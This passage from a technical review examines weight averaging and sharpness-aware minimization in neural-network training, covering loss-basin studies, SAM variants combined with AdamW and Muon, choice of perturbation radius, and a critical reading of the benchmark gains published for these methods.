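Averaging also helps when a valley is steeper on one side. For example, the loss for a single weight x might have a curvature of 10 for negative x and 1 for positive x. The pull back to zero is weaker on the gentle side, so the weight spends more time there and its average is above zero. If the test surface is the same curve shifted left or right by 0.1 with equal probability, the expected test loss is 0.0275 at the training minimum, x = 0, but 0.0091 at x = 0.08, where the training loss is slightly higher.

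Izmailov and colleagues trained a 164-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 and found that SWA's training loss was slightly higher than SGD's, but its test error was about 1.5 percentage points lower. Along the line between the two solutions, the SGD solution was near the edge of a wide flat region, and the loss rose steeply just beyond it. They also moved away from each solution in ten random directions, and had to go much further from the SWA solution to raise the error by the same amount.

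With the same number of epochs, SWA was more accurate than SGD on three networks, by 0.64 to 1.36 points on CIFAR-100 and by about 0.3 points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, ten epochs of SWA raised the accuracy of three already trained networks by 0.6 to 0.8 points, although some of the gain may have come from the additional training.

One of their runs kept the learning rate at 0.05 for all 300 epochs. The individual networks stayed at about 65% accuracy on CIFAR-100, but averaging their weights from epoch 140 onwards produced a network with 81.7% accuracy, without any annealing. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) similarly describes averaging as a way to reduce noise that might replace lowering the learning rate. Averaging should therefore help less in a run that has already lowered its learning rate.

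### Which basin each method reaches

The papers that introduced SAM and its best-known early variants did not compare it with SWA. Kaddour, Liu and colleagues compared the two on 42 tasks in *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* (2022). They first examined the solutions each method reached for two networks: a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100 using SGD with momentum, and a graph network trained with Adam to summarise Python code (the Code2 task). For each network, the baseline, SWA and SAM all started from the same initial weights.

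Kaddour and colleagues checked whether each pair of solutions shared a basin by measuring the loss along the straight line between them. SWA's solution was in the baseline's basin for both networks, which is unsurprising because they averaged positions from the baseline's own run. A high loss barrier separated SAM's solution from the baseline's for both networks.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with Bruno and colleagues' description of SAM as inherently local, because two runs of plain SGD from the same start usually end in different basins too. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of networks that differed only in the order of the data and the random augmentation. For every network except a small one on MNIST, the error halfway between the two solutions rose to the level of random guessing.

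Two copies of a network can end up separated by a loss barrier even when they see the same data in the same order. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed all randomness from training, then slightly changed as little as one weight in one of two identical copies. This reliably produced a barrier between the final networks when the change was made early in training, but not when it was made later.

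SAM's first step already differs from SGD's in nearly every weight, so we would expect the two to end in different basins whether or not SAM tends to seek out better ones. An appendix to *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* reports that SAM runs with different values of ρ also ended in different basins from one another, which fits this explanation. The comparison lacks a control in which a second baseline run has a tiny change at the start, so we can infer little from the barrier about how far SAM can search.

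A loss barrier on the straight line between two solutions is also weaker evidence of separation than it seems. In the two-weight valley L = (ab − 1)²/2, the points (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both have zero loss. The loss at their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), is 0.158, but the curve ab = 1 joins them at zero loss. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) describe the same network, yet the loss halfway between them is 0.5.

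### Switching to SAM late

A better test of SAM's locality is to start SAM from weights that SGD has already trained. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Test error fell after the switch to SAM, but there was no loss barrier between the new solution and the one from SGD alone.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported the same result in more detail in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training*. For a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, using SAM for only the last one to five epochs of a 200-epoch run gave nearly the same test error as using it throughout. The top eigenvalue of the Hessian also dropped to about the level of a full SAM run. Along the line from SAM's solution to SGD's, there was no loss barrier and the curvature gradually increased.

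Their explanation is that SGD's minimum is too sharp for SAM to stay at. Let S be the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the Hessian. For a simplified SAM without the division by the gradient's length, they proved that a minimum can only be stable if

S · (1 + ρ²γS/B) ≤ B/(η²γ)

where B is the batch size, η the learning rate and γ a measure of how strongly the gradient noise lines up with the steep directions. At ρ = 0 this is the known condition for SGD. The ratio between the two limits on S depends only on ρ/η: SAM's limit is 62% of SGD's when ρ = η and 39% when ρ = 2η. Earlier work had found that SGD's solutions sit close to SGD's limit, so they exceed SAM's.

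After the switch, the weights therefore move away from the minimum exponentially fast. They stay in the same valley if its walls become less curved higher up, because SAM is stable there. Zhou and colleagues proved this second claim only for a single weight and full-batch gradients, so the measured lack of a barrier is stronger evidence that the weights stay in the valley.

Switching from SAM to SGD during training also suggests that the choice of basin matters little. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried this with a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. If they switched within the first 70% of epochs, the network generalised no better than one trained with SGD alone. Zhou and colleagues found that most of SAM's advantage disappeared even when they used it for the first 80% of training.

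Frankle and colleagues found that data order stops affecting the final basin after 1.5% to 20% of training, depending on the network. If the same holds for changing the optimizer, these runs finished in a basin that SAM had reached, but without SAM's usual benefit. SAM can evidently lower test error by moving within a basin. It may also be able to cross between basins, but its gains on these image tasks do not seem to depend on doing so.

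### SAM along a path between solutions

Calatrava, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *SAM-on-the-Curve*, applied SAM to the low-loss curves that join separate solutions. They trained two networks w₁ and w₂ independently and connected them with the curve

w(t) = (1 − t)³w₁ + 3t(1 − t)²c₁ + 3t²(1 − t)c₂ + t³w₂

As t goes from 0 to 1, the curve runs from w₁ to w₂, and the two extra sets of weights c₁ and c₂ determine its shape. At each training step, the method picks random points on the curve, computes SAM's gradient at each, and uses these gradients to update only c₁ and c₂. The comparison method does the same with ordinary gradients.

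| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary curve | Curve trained with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy along the curve | 93.2% | 93.5% |
| Accuracy at the midpoint | 92.07% | 92.33% |
| Worst-case rise in loss near the midpoint | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Midpoint accuracy under the strongest defocus blur | 46.35% | 52.44% |

The gain was small on clean images and much larger on heavily blurred ones for three of the four types of blur. For the fourth, glass blur, it was only 0.72 points. Low loss along a path evidently doesn't guarantee that the surroundings are flat, and SAM can make them flatter.

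The evidence is limited because Calatrava and colleagues used only one pair of solutions for each network. They did not test SWA, or a single network trained with SAM for as long as the endpoints and curve combined. The endpoints reached 91.68% and 92.44% accuracy after 30 epochs, which was worse than the average point on either curve, so the 50 epochs of curve training probably explain much of the curves' accuracy. For a small vision transformer, an epoch with SAM took 5.6 times as long as one without.

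### Curvature and averaged SAM

Kaddour and colleagues also combined SWA with SAM by averaging the weights from late in a SAM run, a method they call WASAM. They had noticed that SAM's solutions could be close to a steep rise in the loss. For the WideResNet, moving the weights a short distance towards the baseline solution gave about twice the loss of an equal move in the opposite direction.

Bartlett and colleagues described SAM bouncing between two points on a quadratic surface. The average of those two points is the minimum, which is one reason why averaging should help.

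Kaddour and colleagues compared flatness by computing the Hessian's top eigenvalue for each training batch and taking the median. The table also gives the change in test score from the baseline, in percentage points of accuracy for CIFAR-100 and of F1 (which combines precision and recall) for Code2.

| Method | CIFAR-100: top eigenvalue | CIFAR-100: change in score | Code2: top eigenvalue | Code2: change in score |
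|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 673 | – | 16.65 | – |
| SWA | 265 | +1.62 | 16.79 | +0.83 |
| SAM | 237 | +1.82 | 11.31 | +0.57 |
| Averaged SAM | 117 | +2.24 | 9.96 | +1.10 |

Averaged SAM was the flattest and most accurate on both CIFAR-100 and Code2. The order of the eigenvalues matches the order of the scores on CIFAR-100 but not on Code2. There, SWA improved the score more than SAM did, even though SWA left the top eigenvalue unchanged and SAM lowered it by a third. Curvature at a single point does not reflect a steep rise in the loss a short distance away, so it may not capture the kind of flatness that averaging provides.

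SAM's solution on Code2 was not a minimum. Its Hessian had many negative as well as positive eigenvalues, so the loss curved downwards in some directions. Its training loss was 0.178, while the lowest on a random plane through it was 0.067, at a point some distance away. SAM still beat Adam on the test score, so in this case its benefit did not come from settling in a flat minimum.

### Results on 42 tasks

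The full benchmark covered 20 image tasks, 10 language tasks and 12 graph tasks, such as predicting the properties of molecules or links between scientific papers. Kaddour and colleagues ran each method with at least three random seeds. They used validation data to choose ρ from five values between 0.01 and 0.2, and to choose whether to start averaging after 50%, 60%, 75% or 90% of training.

The table counts how often one method's average score was higher than another's. In the self-supervised tasks, the networks learned from images without labels.

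| Tasks | Number | SWA beat baseline | SAM beat baseline | SAM beat SWA | Averaged SAM beat both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised images | 8 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Self-supervised images | 12 | 9 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| Language | 10 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| Graphs | 12 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| All | 42 | 29 | 33 | 24 | 20 |

Neither method is better overall. SAM did better than SWA in every comparison on supervised image and language tasks, while SWA did better in 10 of 12 comparisons on graph tasks. In these counts, a difference of 0.01 points matters as much as one of 2 points, and many of the differences are smaller than their standard errors.

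Whether SAM or SWA works better can depend as much on the network as on the data. On a task that predicts citations between papers, SAM raised one graph network's score by 1.32 points, while SWA lowered it by 0.05. With another type of graph network on the same data, SWA raised the score by 1.15 points and SAM lowered it by 0.31.

Several of the paper's summary figures look different when checked against its tables:

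- The text reports that SAM was best on 7 of 10 language tasks. That count appears to include near-ties, since SAM had the highest average on five and averaged SAM had it on the other five.
- The text has SAM beating the baseline on 4 of 12 graph tasks, but the tables show five. One of the five gains is 0.08 points with a standard error of 0.09.
- The text gives −0.30 points as the worst result for any of the methods. The tables include −0.33 for SAM on a molecule task and −0.46 for averaged SAM on a small language task.
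- The text reports that averaged SAM did better in 39 of 42 cases, but this compares it only with the worse of SWA and SAM. The averages in the tables give 38. Averaged SAM beat both methods in 20 cases.

Averaged SAM is still the safest choice of the three, because it beat the baseline on 37 tasks.

Kaddour and colleagues investigated why the methods sometimes failed. On one language task, SWA reached a lower training loss than Adam but a higher test loss, and its predictions were almost identical to Adam's, so averaging had changed very little. On a protein task where neither method helped, the point with the lowest training loss on the line between solutions was far from the point with the lowest test loss. Finding a flatter or lower point on the training loss surface is of little use when it matches the test loss surface so poorly.

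### Limits of the comparison

SAM used about twice as much computation as SWA, because all methods trained for the same number of epochs and SAM computes two gradients per step. On CIFAR-100 with a WideResNet, SAM beat SWA by 0.20 points. Izmailov and colleagues had found that training for 50% more epochs improved SWA by 0.69 points on the same dataset with the same type of network, so with equal computation SWA might have beaten SAM here. The same imbalance affects most comparisons of SAM with plain SGD.

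Kaddour and colleagues also changed the original SWA method slightly, averaging weights from the baseline run while its learning rate was falling instead of keeping the rate high. When they tried a constant rate of 0.05 for the last quarter of training with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, SWA's accuracy fell by 0.66 points. They ran this test on one network with one learning rate, so a better-chosen rate might have helped.

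All methods shared settings such as the learning rate and weight decay, mostly taken from earlier work. Kaddour and colleagues acknowledge that this may have held back SWA and SAM, but tuning each method separately would have required too many runs. The size of a gain also depends on how good the baseline is. With basic augmentation, the ResNet-18 baseline reached 76.40%, and averaged SAM improved it by 1.01 points. Stronger augmentation lowered the baseline to 67.59%, and averaged SAM improved that by 4.17 points.

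Changing the base optimizer had an even larger effect. With SGD, SAM raised a ResNet-34's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 1.91 points and SWA by 1.50. With AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately, SAM lowered accuracy by 2.29 points while SWA raised it by 0.57. This was a single run with ρ fixed at 0.05 and the learning rate unchanged, and AdamW's baseline was four points below SGD's. The settings may have been wrong for AdamW, but the result shows that SAM's gains with one base optimizer do not automatically carry over to another.

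## Running SAM with SGD, AdamW and Muon

SAM can run on top of any base optimizer because it changes only the gradient that the optimizer receives. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (Zhong, Milsom and Murray, 2026) therefore treats the choice of norm, which measures the size of a perturbation, as separate from the choice of update rule, which turns the gradient from the perturbed point into a step. In the paper's ImageNet tests, the best norm depended on the update rule.

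### A template with two choices

In their template, one training step runs as follows:

1. Compute the gradient g at the current weights w.
2. Among all perturbations e with ‖e‖ ≤ ρ in the chosen norm, find the one with the largest g · e.
3. Compute the gradient φ = ∇L(w + e).
4. Give φ to the base optimizer, which updates w.

For small ρ, this approximately minimises L(w) + ρ‖g‖\*, where g is the gradient and ‖g‖\* is the largest value that g · e can take when e has norm 1. The penalty on the gradient therefore depends on the norm chosen for e. With the Euclidean norm, ‖g‖\* is the length of the gradient, which gives the usual L + ρ‖∇L‖.

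Momentum, Adam's scaling and weight decay all enter in step 4, and they use φ instead of g. SGD with momentum adds φ to a decaying sum of earlier gradients from perturbed points. AdamW keeps two running averages for each weight, m for φ and v for φ², and takes the step

w_new = w − η · (m/√v + λw)

apart from some small corrections. The weight decay term λw uses the original weights, not the perturbed ones.

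The update rule can cancel part of SAM's change to the gradient. In the earlier two-weight example, the plain gradient was (1, 1) and SAM's was (1.354, 1.035), so SGD with SAM moves x, the weight with the higher curvature, 31% further than y. Adam's first step divides each gradient entry by its own size, so both weights move by η with or without SAM. If SAM enlarged one weight's gradient by the same factor at every step, Adam would cancel the change. Under Adam, SAM makes a difference only when it changes a gradient's sign or how its size varies over time.

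### Four ways to measure a perturbation

Standard SAM's perturbation, ρ · g/‖g‖, comes from the Euclidean norm, which treats all weights alike. One radius covers the whole network, so layers with larger gradients receive a larger share of the perturbation.

Adaptive SAM (ASAM), which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, measures each weight's change relative to the weight's size. It responds to the objection that rescaling the weights can change sharpness without changing the network's output. As Ueno, Hayashi and Kato explain in *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026), ASAM requires ‖T⁻¹e‖ ≤ ρ, where T is a diagonal matrix containing the absolute value of each weight plus a small constant. The perturbation is then

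e = ρ · T²g/‖Tg‖

For example, in the two-weight valley L = (ab − 1)²/2, at (a, b) = (2, 0.55) with ρ = 0.1, SAM's perturbation raises a by 1.3% and b by 18%. ASAM's raises both by 7.1%, and would do so for any other pair of positive weights with the same product, so the loss at the perturbed point is the same for all these pairs. Every point along this valley is therefore equally sharp under ASAM, which does not share SAM's drift towards a = b.

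Fisher SAM, from Kim and colleagues (2022), measures how much a perturbation changes the probabilities that the model predicts. It uses the Fisher matrix F, the average of ssᵀ, where s is the gradient of the log-probability of a label. As Jacobsen and Arvanitidis set out in *Monge SAM* (2025), the constraint is eᵀFe ≤ ρ² and the perturbation is

e = ρ · F⁻¹g/√(gᵀF⁻¹g)

If F is diagonal, with entries 10 for x and 1 for y, and the gradient is (1, 1), the perturbation is ρ · (0.095, 0.953). It is mostly along y because changes in x affect the predictions more, so the constraint limits them more tightly.

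In the exact version, sharp and flat minima would look nearly the same for a classifier that fits its training data closely. F is then close to the Hessian, so the constraint limits the curvature's contribution to the rise in loss to about ρ²/2 at every minimum. In practice, F is too large to store or invert, so implementations keep only its diagonal, which they estimate from squared minibatch gradients. They also replace each inverse entry 1/f with 1/(1 + cf), where c is a constant, which makes the norm a compromise between Fisher and Euclidean.

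Jacobsen and Arvanitidis propose a simpler norm that includes the slope of the loss. The resulting perturbation is SAM's divided by √(1 + ‖g‖²), where g is the gradient, so it points in the same direction but is shorter, especially where the loss is steep. It is 42% shorter at a gradient length of 1.414 and 0.5% shorter at 0.1.

Zhong and colleagues' own norm uses the fact that most of a network's weights form matrices, each of which multiplies the input to a layer. The spectral norm of a change to such a matrix is the most that it can alter the layer's output for an input of length 1. To find the perturbation, they write the layer's gradient matrix as G = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U and V are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values, which measure how strongly G stretches an input along each direction. The perturbation for that layer is

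E = ρ · UVᵀ

which keeps the directions but makes every singular value equal to ρ. If G has singular values of 3 and 1, the Euclidean perturbation for that matrix alone has 0.95ρ and 0.32ρ, and the spectral one has ρ and ρ. It therefore tests weak directions as hard as strong ones.

Each matrix gets the full radius ρ, rather than sharing one radius across the whole network. Biases and normalisation parameters are not matrices, so they have a separate Euclidean perturbation. In a smaller test on CIFAR-100, perturbing them did not consistently improve results.

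### Muon's update

Muon, which Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the same operation to the update. It keeps a momentum matrix M for each hidden layer and replaces all of that matrix's non-zero singular values with 1:

M_new = βM + (1 − β)G

W_new = W − η · Ortho(M_new)

Here Ortho(M) is UVᵀ, where M = UΣVᵀ. A step changes the layer's output by at most η for an input of length 1. With SAM, φ replaces G.

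Computing U and V exactly at every step would be slow, so Muon uses a few rounds of Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication. The simplest version replaces X with 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX, which turns a singular value s into 1.5s − 0.5s³. Over three rounds, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. AdamW or SGD updates the remaining parameters, including the final classification layer.

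Many developers of large language models have adopted Muon, and Zhong and colleagues cite the technical reports for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 as examples. Muon, like Adam, discards some information about size, so if SAM changes only the singular values of the momentum and not its directions, Muon takes the same step as it would without SAM.

### The ImageNet comparison

Zhong and colleagues trained ViT-S/16 on ImageNet for 300 epochs and ResNet-50 for 120. ViT-S/16 is a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of 16 × 16 pixel patches, and ResNet-50 is a convolutional network. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay without SAM, then kept those settings for SAM and tuned only its radius. The table gives average validation accuracy over three runs. SGDW is SGD with separate weight decay.

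| Perturbation | ViT-S/16, AdamW | ViT-S/16, Muon | ResNet-50, SGDW | ResNet-50, Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.26% | 74.95% | 77.35% | 77.05% |
| Euclidean | 79.17% | 79.97% | 77.99% | 77.84% |
| Spectral | 78.71% | 80.23% | 77.77% | 78.55% |

The Euclidean perturbation added about 5 points on the transformer and 0.6 to 0.8 on ResNet-50, with or without Muon. With Muon, the spectral perturbation added 5.28 points on the transformer and 1.50 on ResNet-50. It added only 4.45 on the transformer with AdamW and 0.42 on ResNet-50 with SGDW. The spectral perturbation was therefore the best one to use with Muon on both networks, but it was worse than the Euclidean one with AdamW and SGDW.

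On the transformer, most of the benefit came from using any perturbation at all, since with Muon the spectral norm gained only 0.26 points over the Euclidean norm. The choice of norm mattered more on ResNet-50, where the difference was 0.71 points. The large gains on the transformer also show that SAM can work with AdamW, although the combination lowered accuracy in the single untuned ResNet-34 run of the earlier averaging study.

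The spectral method changes the norm used in standard SAM and also gives each layer its own radius. To separate these effects, Zhong and colleagues tested on ResNet-50 a Euclidean perturbation with a separate radius for each layer. Accuracy was 77.67% with SGDW and 77.49% with Muon, below standard SAM in both cases. The gain with Muon therefore depends on the spectral norm.

This test also helps to rule out a larger hyperparameter search as the explanation for the spectral method's results. The spectral method has two radii, one for matrices and one for other parameters, so its ResNet-50 search grid had 30 combinations, while standard SAM's had five. The layerwise Euclidean method had 36 combinations and still did worse than standard SAM, so a larger search does not guarantee a better result.

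It is not yet clear why the spectral perturbation suits Muon. In a sweep of radii with a smaller transformer on CIFAR-100, Muon kept the singular values of the weight matrices more evenly spread than AdamW did. Zhong and colleagues suggest that this may leave the network enough capacity to tolerate a spectral perturbation. Lower sharpness does not obviously explain the result, because at a given generalisation gap the spectral methods nearly always ended at sharper minima, even when sharpness was measured with the spectral norm.

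The SAM runs had as many epochs as the runs without SAM, so they needed about twice as much computation. The experiments covered only image classification, whereas Muon is used mainly to train language models.

### Saving the second gradient

Early methods for speeding up SAM did its extra computation less often or on less data. *Adaptively Sampling-Reusing-Mixing Decomposed Gradients to Speed Up Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2025) describes two such methods from 2022. LookSAM computes SAM's gradient at every fifth step and reuses earlier gradients in between, so it averages about 1.2 gradient computations per step. ESAM perturbs only some of the weights and concentrates on the training examples that affect sharpness most.

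Another early method, SS-SAM, applies SAM at randomly chosen steps. *EMASAM* (Ratchatorn and Tanaka, 2026) tested it with a one-half probability of applying SAM at each step. On a ResNet-18, it kept about 80% of SAM's average gain over four small image datasets. With ViT-B/16, a larger vision transformer, it kept only about a fifth of SAM's gain on ImageNet.

Newer methods avoid the extra gradient completely by taking the perturbation from information that the training run already stores. In 2024, Becker and colleagues proposed MSAM, which uses momentum because an average of past gradients points roughly uphill. In Ratchatorn and Tanaka's later experiments with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, MSAM reached 75.83% accuracy, below the 76.45% of plain SGD. On ViT-B/16 it reached 71.59%, slightly above SAM's 71.19%.

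Zhai, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Muon*, brought the idea to Muon. Their starting point is MuSAM, which combines a Euclidean perturbation for each weight matrix with Muon's update. It is very close to the layerwise Euclidean method in Zhong and colleagues' comparison. MoMuSAM then replaces the gradient in the perturbation with the momentum matrix M from the previous step:

E = ρ · M/‖M‖

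MoMuSAM computes one gradient at W + E, adds it to the momentum and takes an ordinary Muon step. The table shows the test accuracy of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 after equal time on one graphics processor (GPU).

| Method | 200 seconds | 1,100 seconds | 2,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 68.68% | 81.94% | 86.53% |
| Muon | 83.74% | 88.96% | 90.02% |
| MuSAM | 83.44% | 89.10% | 89.91% |
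| MoMuSAM | 84.30% | 89.22% | 90.23% |

SAM took more than 1,100 seconds to reach the accuracy that MoMuSAM had after 200 seconds. Muon's update accounts for nearly all of this difference, since Muon without perturbation was only about half a point behind MoMuSAM at 200 seconds and 0.21 points behind at the end. MuSAM finished slightly below plain Muon because computing a second gradient at each step left time for fewer steps.

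A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 reached a final accuracy of 74.18% with Muon, 74.62% with MuSAM and 75.14% with MoMuSAM. With SAM it reached only 68.98%, about 12 points below Chen and Zhou's SAM result on the same dataset with the same type of network. The training recipes evidently differed greatly, so this comparison does not show that MoMuSAM would beat a strong SAM run.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement over Muon comes from the perturbation. Zhai and colleagues tuned the baselines by grid search but took the settings for their own methods from their convergence theory. For T training steps, η and ρ are both T^(−3/4) and the momentum coefficient is 1 − T^(−1/2), which gives 0.001 and 0.99 for 10,000 steps. The methods therefore probably differed from the Muon baseline in learning rate and momentum as well. At these settings, the perturbation is also tiny, one-tenth the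 length of a single Muon step for a matrix with 100 non-zero singular values.

They argue that momentum helps because it averages out minibatch noise, so the perturbation points closer to the uphill direction for the full training loss. They proved that the upper bound on the resulting error shrinks faster with the number of steps for MoMuSAM than for MuSAM. But Luo and colleagues' analysis of standard SAM suggests that the minibatch noise is useful, because perturbations computed from other examples do not penalise the variance of the gradients.

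F-SAM takes the opposite approach to MoMuSAM. *Leveraging Extragradient for Effective Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Deep Learning* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as subtracting a running average of past gradients from the perturbation, which leaves the part specific to the minibatch. Both methods have reported gains over their baselines. Zhai and colleagues also measured lower curvature with momentum. The top Hessian eigenvalue was 30.2 for Muon, 8.7 for MuSAM and 5.6 for MoMuSAM. A test that changed only the perturbation, with the learning rate and momentum fixed, would help resolve the conflict.

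### Perturbing away from a moving average

Ratchatorn and Tanaka's EMASAM uses an exponential moving average of the weights, which many training runs already keep because it often performs better than the latest weights. After each step, the average keeps 99% of its old value and takes 1% from the new weights. EMASAM computes its gradient at

w_avg + ρ · (w − w_avg)/‖w − w_avg‖

and applies it to the current weights w. The averaged weights become the final model.

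This direction can be uphill or downhill, depending on the stage of training. When the weights are circling the bottom of a basin, their average lies nearer the centre, so moving from the average towards the current weights usually raises the loss. When the weights are still moving downhill, they are ahead of their average, and the same move lowers the loss. Ratchatorn and Tanaka call the direction a softer substitute for the worst case.

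They compared EMASAM with SAM and with an ordinary moving average. The base optimizer was AdamW for ViT-B/16 and SGD for the other networks.

| Network and dataset | No SAM or averaging | SAM | Moving average | EMASAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 77.62% | 79.80% | 79.25% | 79.87% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 77.21% | 79.41% | 81.50% | 82.34% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 81.50% | 84.05% | 81.96% | 82.96% |
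| PyramidNet, CIFAR-100 | 75.92% | 79.15% | 80.74% | 81.86% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.45% | 76.71% | 76.51% | 76.87% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 69.16% | 71.19% | 71.04% | 72.00% |

EMASAM beat SAM in five of these six cases with half as many gradient computations. Ratchatorn and Tanaka counted gradients instead of timing the runs, so the time saved is uncertain. EMASAM also needs memory for the second copy of the weights.

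Much of EMASAM's advantage seems to come from averaging. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary moving average already beat SAM with ResNet-50 and PyramidNet. In tuning runs with ResNet-50, EMASAM reached 81.74% with ρ = 0.01, which computes the gradient almost exactly at the average, and 82.34% with the best value, ρ = 2. The perturbation therefore contributed at most about 0.6 points of EMASAM's 2.9-point lead over SAM. SAM with averaged weights would be a closer comparison, but it was not included here, although it did well in the 42-task benchmark.

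SAM may also have had the wrong radius for the transformer. Ratchatorn and Tanaka used ρ = 0.05 for every SAM run, and SAM added 2.0 points on ViT-B/16. Zhong and colleagues chose a radius about nine times larger for ViT-S/16 with AdamW, and SAM added 4.9 points. A better radius for SAM could easily eliminate EMASAM's 0.8-point lead on ViT-B/16.

### Choosing the radius

Foret and colleagues' default of 0.05 is a reasonable first value for Euclidean SAM with SGD on a convolutional network. Other norms and networks can need very different numbers, as these published settings show:

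| Perturbation | Base optimizer | Network | Radius ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | SGD | WideResNet and others | 0.05 |
| Euclidean | AdamW | ViT-S/16 | 0.46 |
| Euclidean | Muon | ViT-S/16 | 0.70 |
| Weight-scaled (ASAM) | SGD | ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 | 0.5 |
| Spectral, for each matrix | AdamW | ViT-S/16 | 0.00066 |
| Spectral, for each matrix | Muon | ViT-S/16 | 0.0010 |

The values measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. If every weight had a size of 0.1, ASAM with a radius of 0.5 would produce the same perturbation as SAM with a radius of 0.05. The spectral-norm radius of 0.0010 applies to every direction in every matrix. ViT-S/16 has 48 matrices in its main layers with 384 singular values each, so the whole perturbation has a Euclidean length of about 0.0010 × √(48 × 384) = 0.14. This is still only a fifth of 0.70, the Euclidean radius that worked best with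 the same optimizer.

Too large a radius can undo SAM's benefit. *Friendly Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2024), which introduced F-SAM, reports that doubling the best radius on CIFAR-100 lowered SAM's accuracy from 80.88% to 78.83%. F-SAM still reached 80.30% at the larger radius.

Jacobsen and Arvanitidis show that a large radius can also pull the weights towards a peak or saddle point. Suppose the loss has a peak at x = 0 and the weight is at x = 0.1. With ρ = 0.3, the uphill move overshoots the peak and lands at −0.2. The loss falls to the left of that point, so SAM moves the original weight left, towards the peak, while plain gradient descent would move it right.

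Practitioners usually keep the radius ρ constant throughout training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that shrinking it over the epochs made generalisation worse. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) argues that a fixed radius may be too small to escape very sharp regions and unnecessarily large in flat ones, and proposes adapting it to the local curvature. *Enhancing Sharpness-Aware Minimization by Learning Perturbation Radius* (2024) instead adjusts ρ by gradient descent during training to reduce the squared difference between validation and training loss.

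In pruned networks, most weights are fixed at zero, so the perturbation can change only the remaining weights. Ueno and colleagues divide the radius by √(1 − s), where s is the fraction of weights removed, to keep the average change per original weight constant. With 90% removed, their ASAM radius rises from 0.5 to about 1.6.

For language models, the best radius may be much smaller or even zero. *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* (2025) found that SAM typically did best at a radius of 0.1, the smallest non-zero value tested, and got rapidly worse at larger values.

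A search for SAM's radius can follow Zhong and colleagues, who tuned the base optimizer first. They then tried four or five radii for standard SAM, each about 1.5 to 2 times the previous one, in runs half as long as the final ones. For a new network or norm, the range should be wide enough that the best radius is not at either end.

### Separate perturbations on each accelerator

The radius also depends on how many examples share a perturbation. In Zhong and colleagues' ImageNet runs, eight GPUs split each batch of 4,096 images, and each computed its own perturbation from its 512 images. They then combined only the gradients from the perturbed points.

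A run on 32 GPUs with the same total batch would use groups of 128, so according to Luo and colleagues' analysis, SAM would penalise gradient variance more strongly at the same ρ. Moving a training recipe to different hardware can therefore change SAM's effect even when every listed setting stays the same. Reproducing a result requires knowing the group size as well as ρ. A run on fewer GPUs can match the group size by processing several groups in turn on each GPU.

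MoMuSAM and EMASAM lose this variation in ordinary parallel training. Every GPU holds the same momentum and averaged weights, so all groups share one perturbation, however many GPUs there are.

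## The reported benchmark gains and the disputes over them

SAM became popular because Foret and colleagues reported in 2020 that it lowered test error on nearly every image task they tried. Researchers have since disputed how much of that gain extra computation or better tuning would have produced anyway, and whether SAM's many variants improve on the original.

### The original image results

Foret and colleagues trained several large convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three levels of augmentation, running each configuration five times. To match SAM's computation, they also trained each baseline for twice as many epochs and kept the better of its two scores. SAM had the lower average test error in all 30 comparisons. On CIFAR-10 with the strongest augmentation, a WideResNet had 1.6% error with SAM and 2.2% without it.

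The size of the gain depended heavily on the rest of the training recipe. The table gives the test error of a PyramidNet on CIFAR-100. AutoAugment alters the training images in ways selected by an automated search, and ShakeDrop randomly disturbs the output of layers during training.

| Recipe | Without SAM | With SAM | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic augmentation | 19.7% | 14.6% | 5.1 |
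| AutoAugment | 14.6% | 11.6% | 3.0 |
| Basic augmentation and ShakeDrop | 14.5% | 13.3% | 1.2 |
| AutoAugment and ShakeDrop | 10.6% | 10.3% | 0.3 |

Adding either SAM or AutoAugment to the basic recipe lowered the error to 14.6%. SAM and the other measures against overfitting seem to correct some of the same problem, so a large gain over a lightly regularised baseline does not reliably predict the gain over a strongly regularised one.

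SAM also helped with fine-tuning, in which a network pretrained on a large dataset trains briefly on a smaller one. It lowered the error of two pretrained EfficientNets on all eight smaller datasets. The reductions ranged from 1.35 percentage points on a set of aircraft photographs to 0.04 points, or four of the 10,000 test images, on CIFAR-10.

Foret and colleagues also fine-tuned the larger EfficientNet on ImageNet itself and reported 11.39% error, then a record, compared with 11.8% without SAM. But the public checkpoint they started from also has 11.8% error, so they seem to have compared ten more epochs with SAM to no further training. Some of the 0.4-point gain may therefore come from the extra training.

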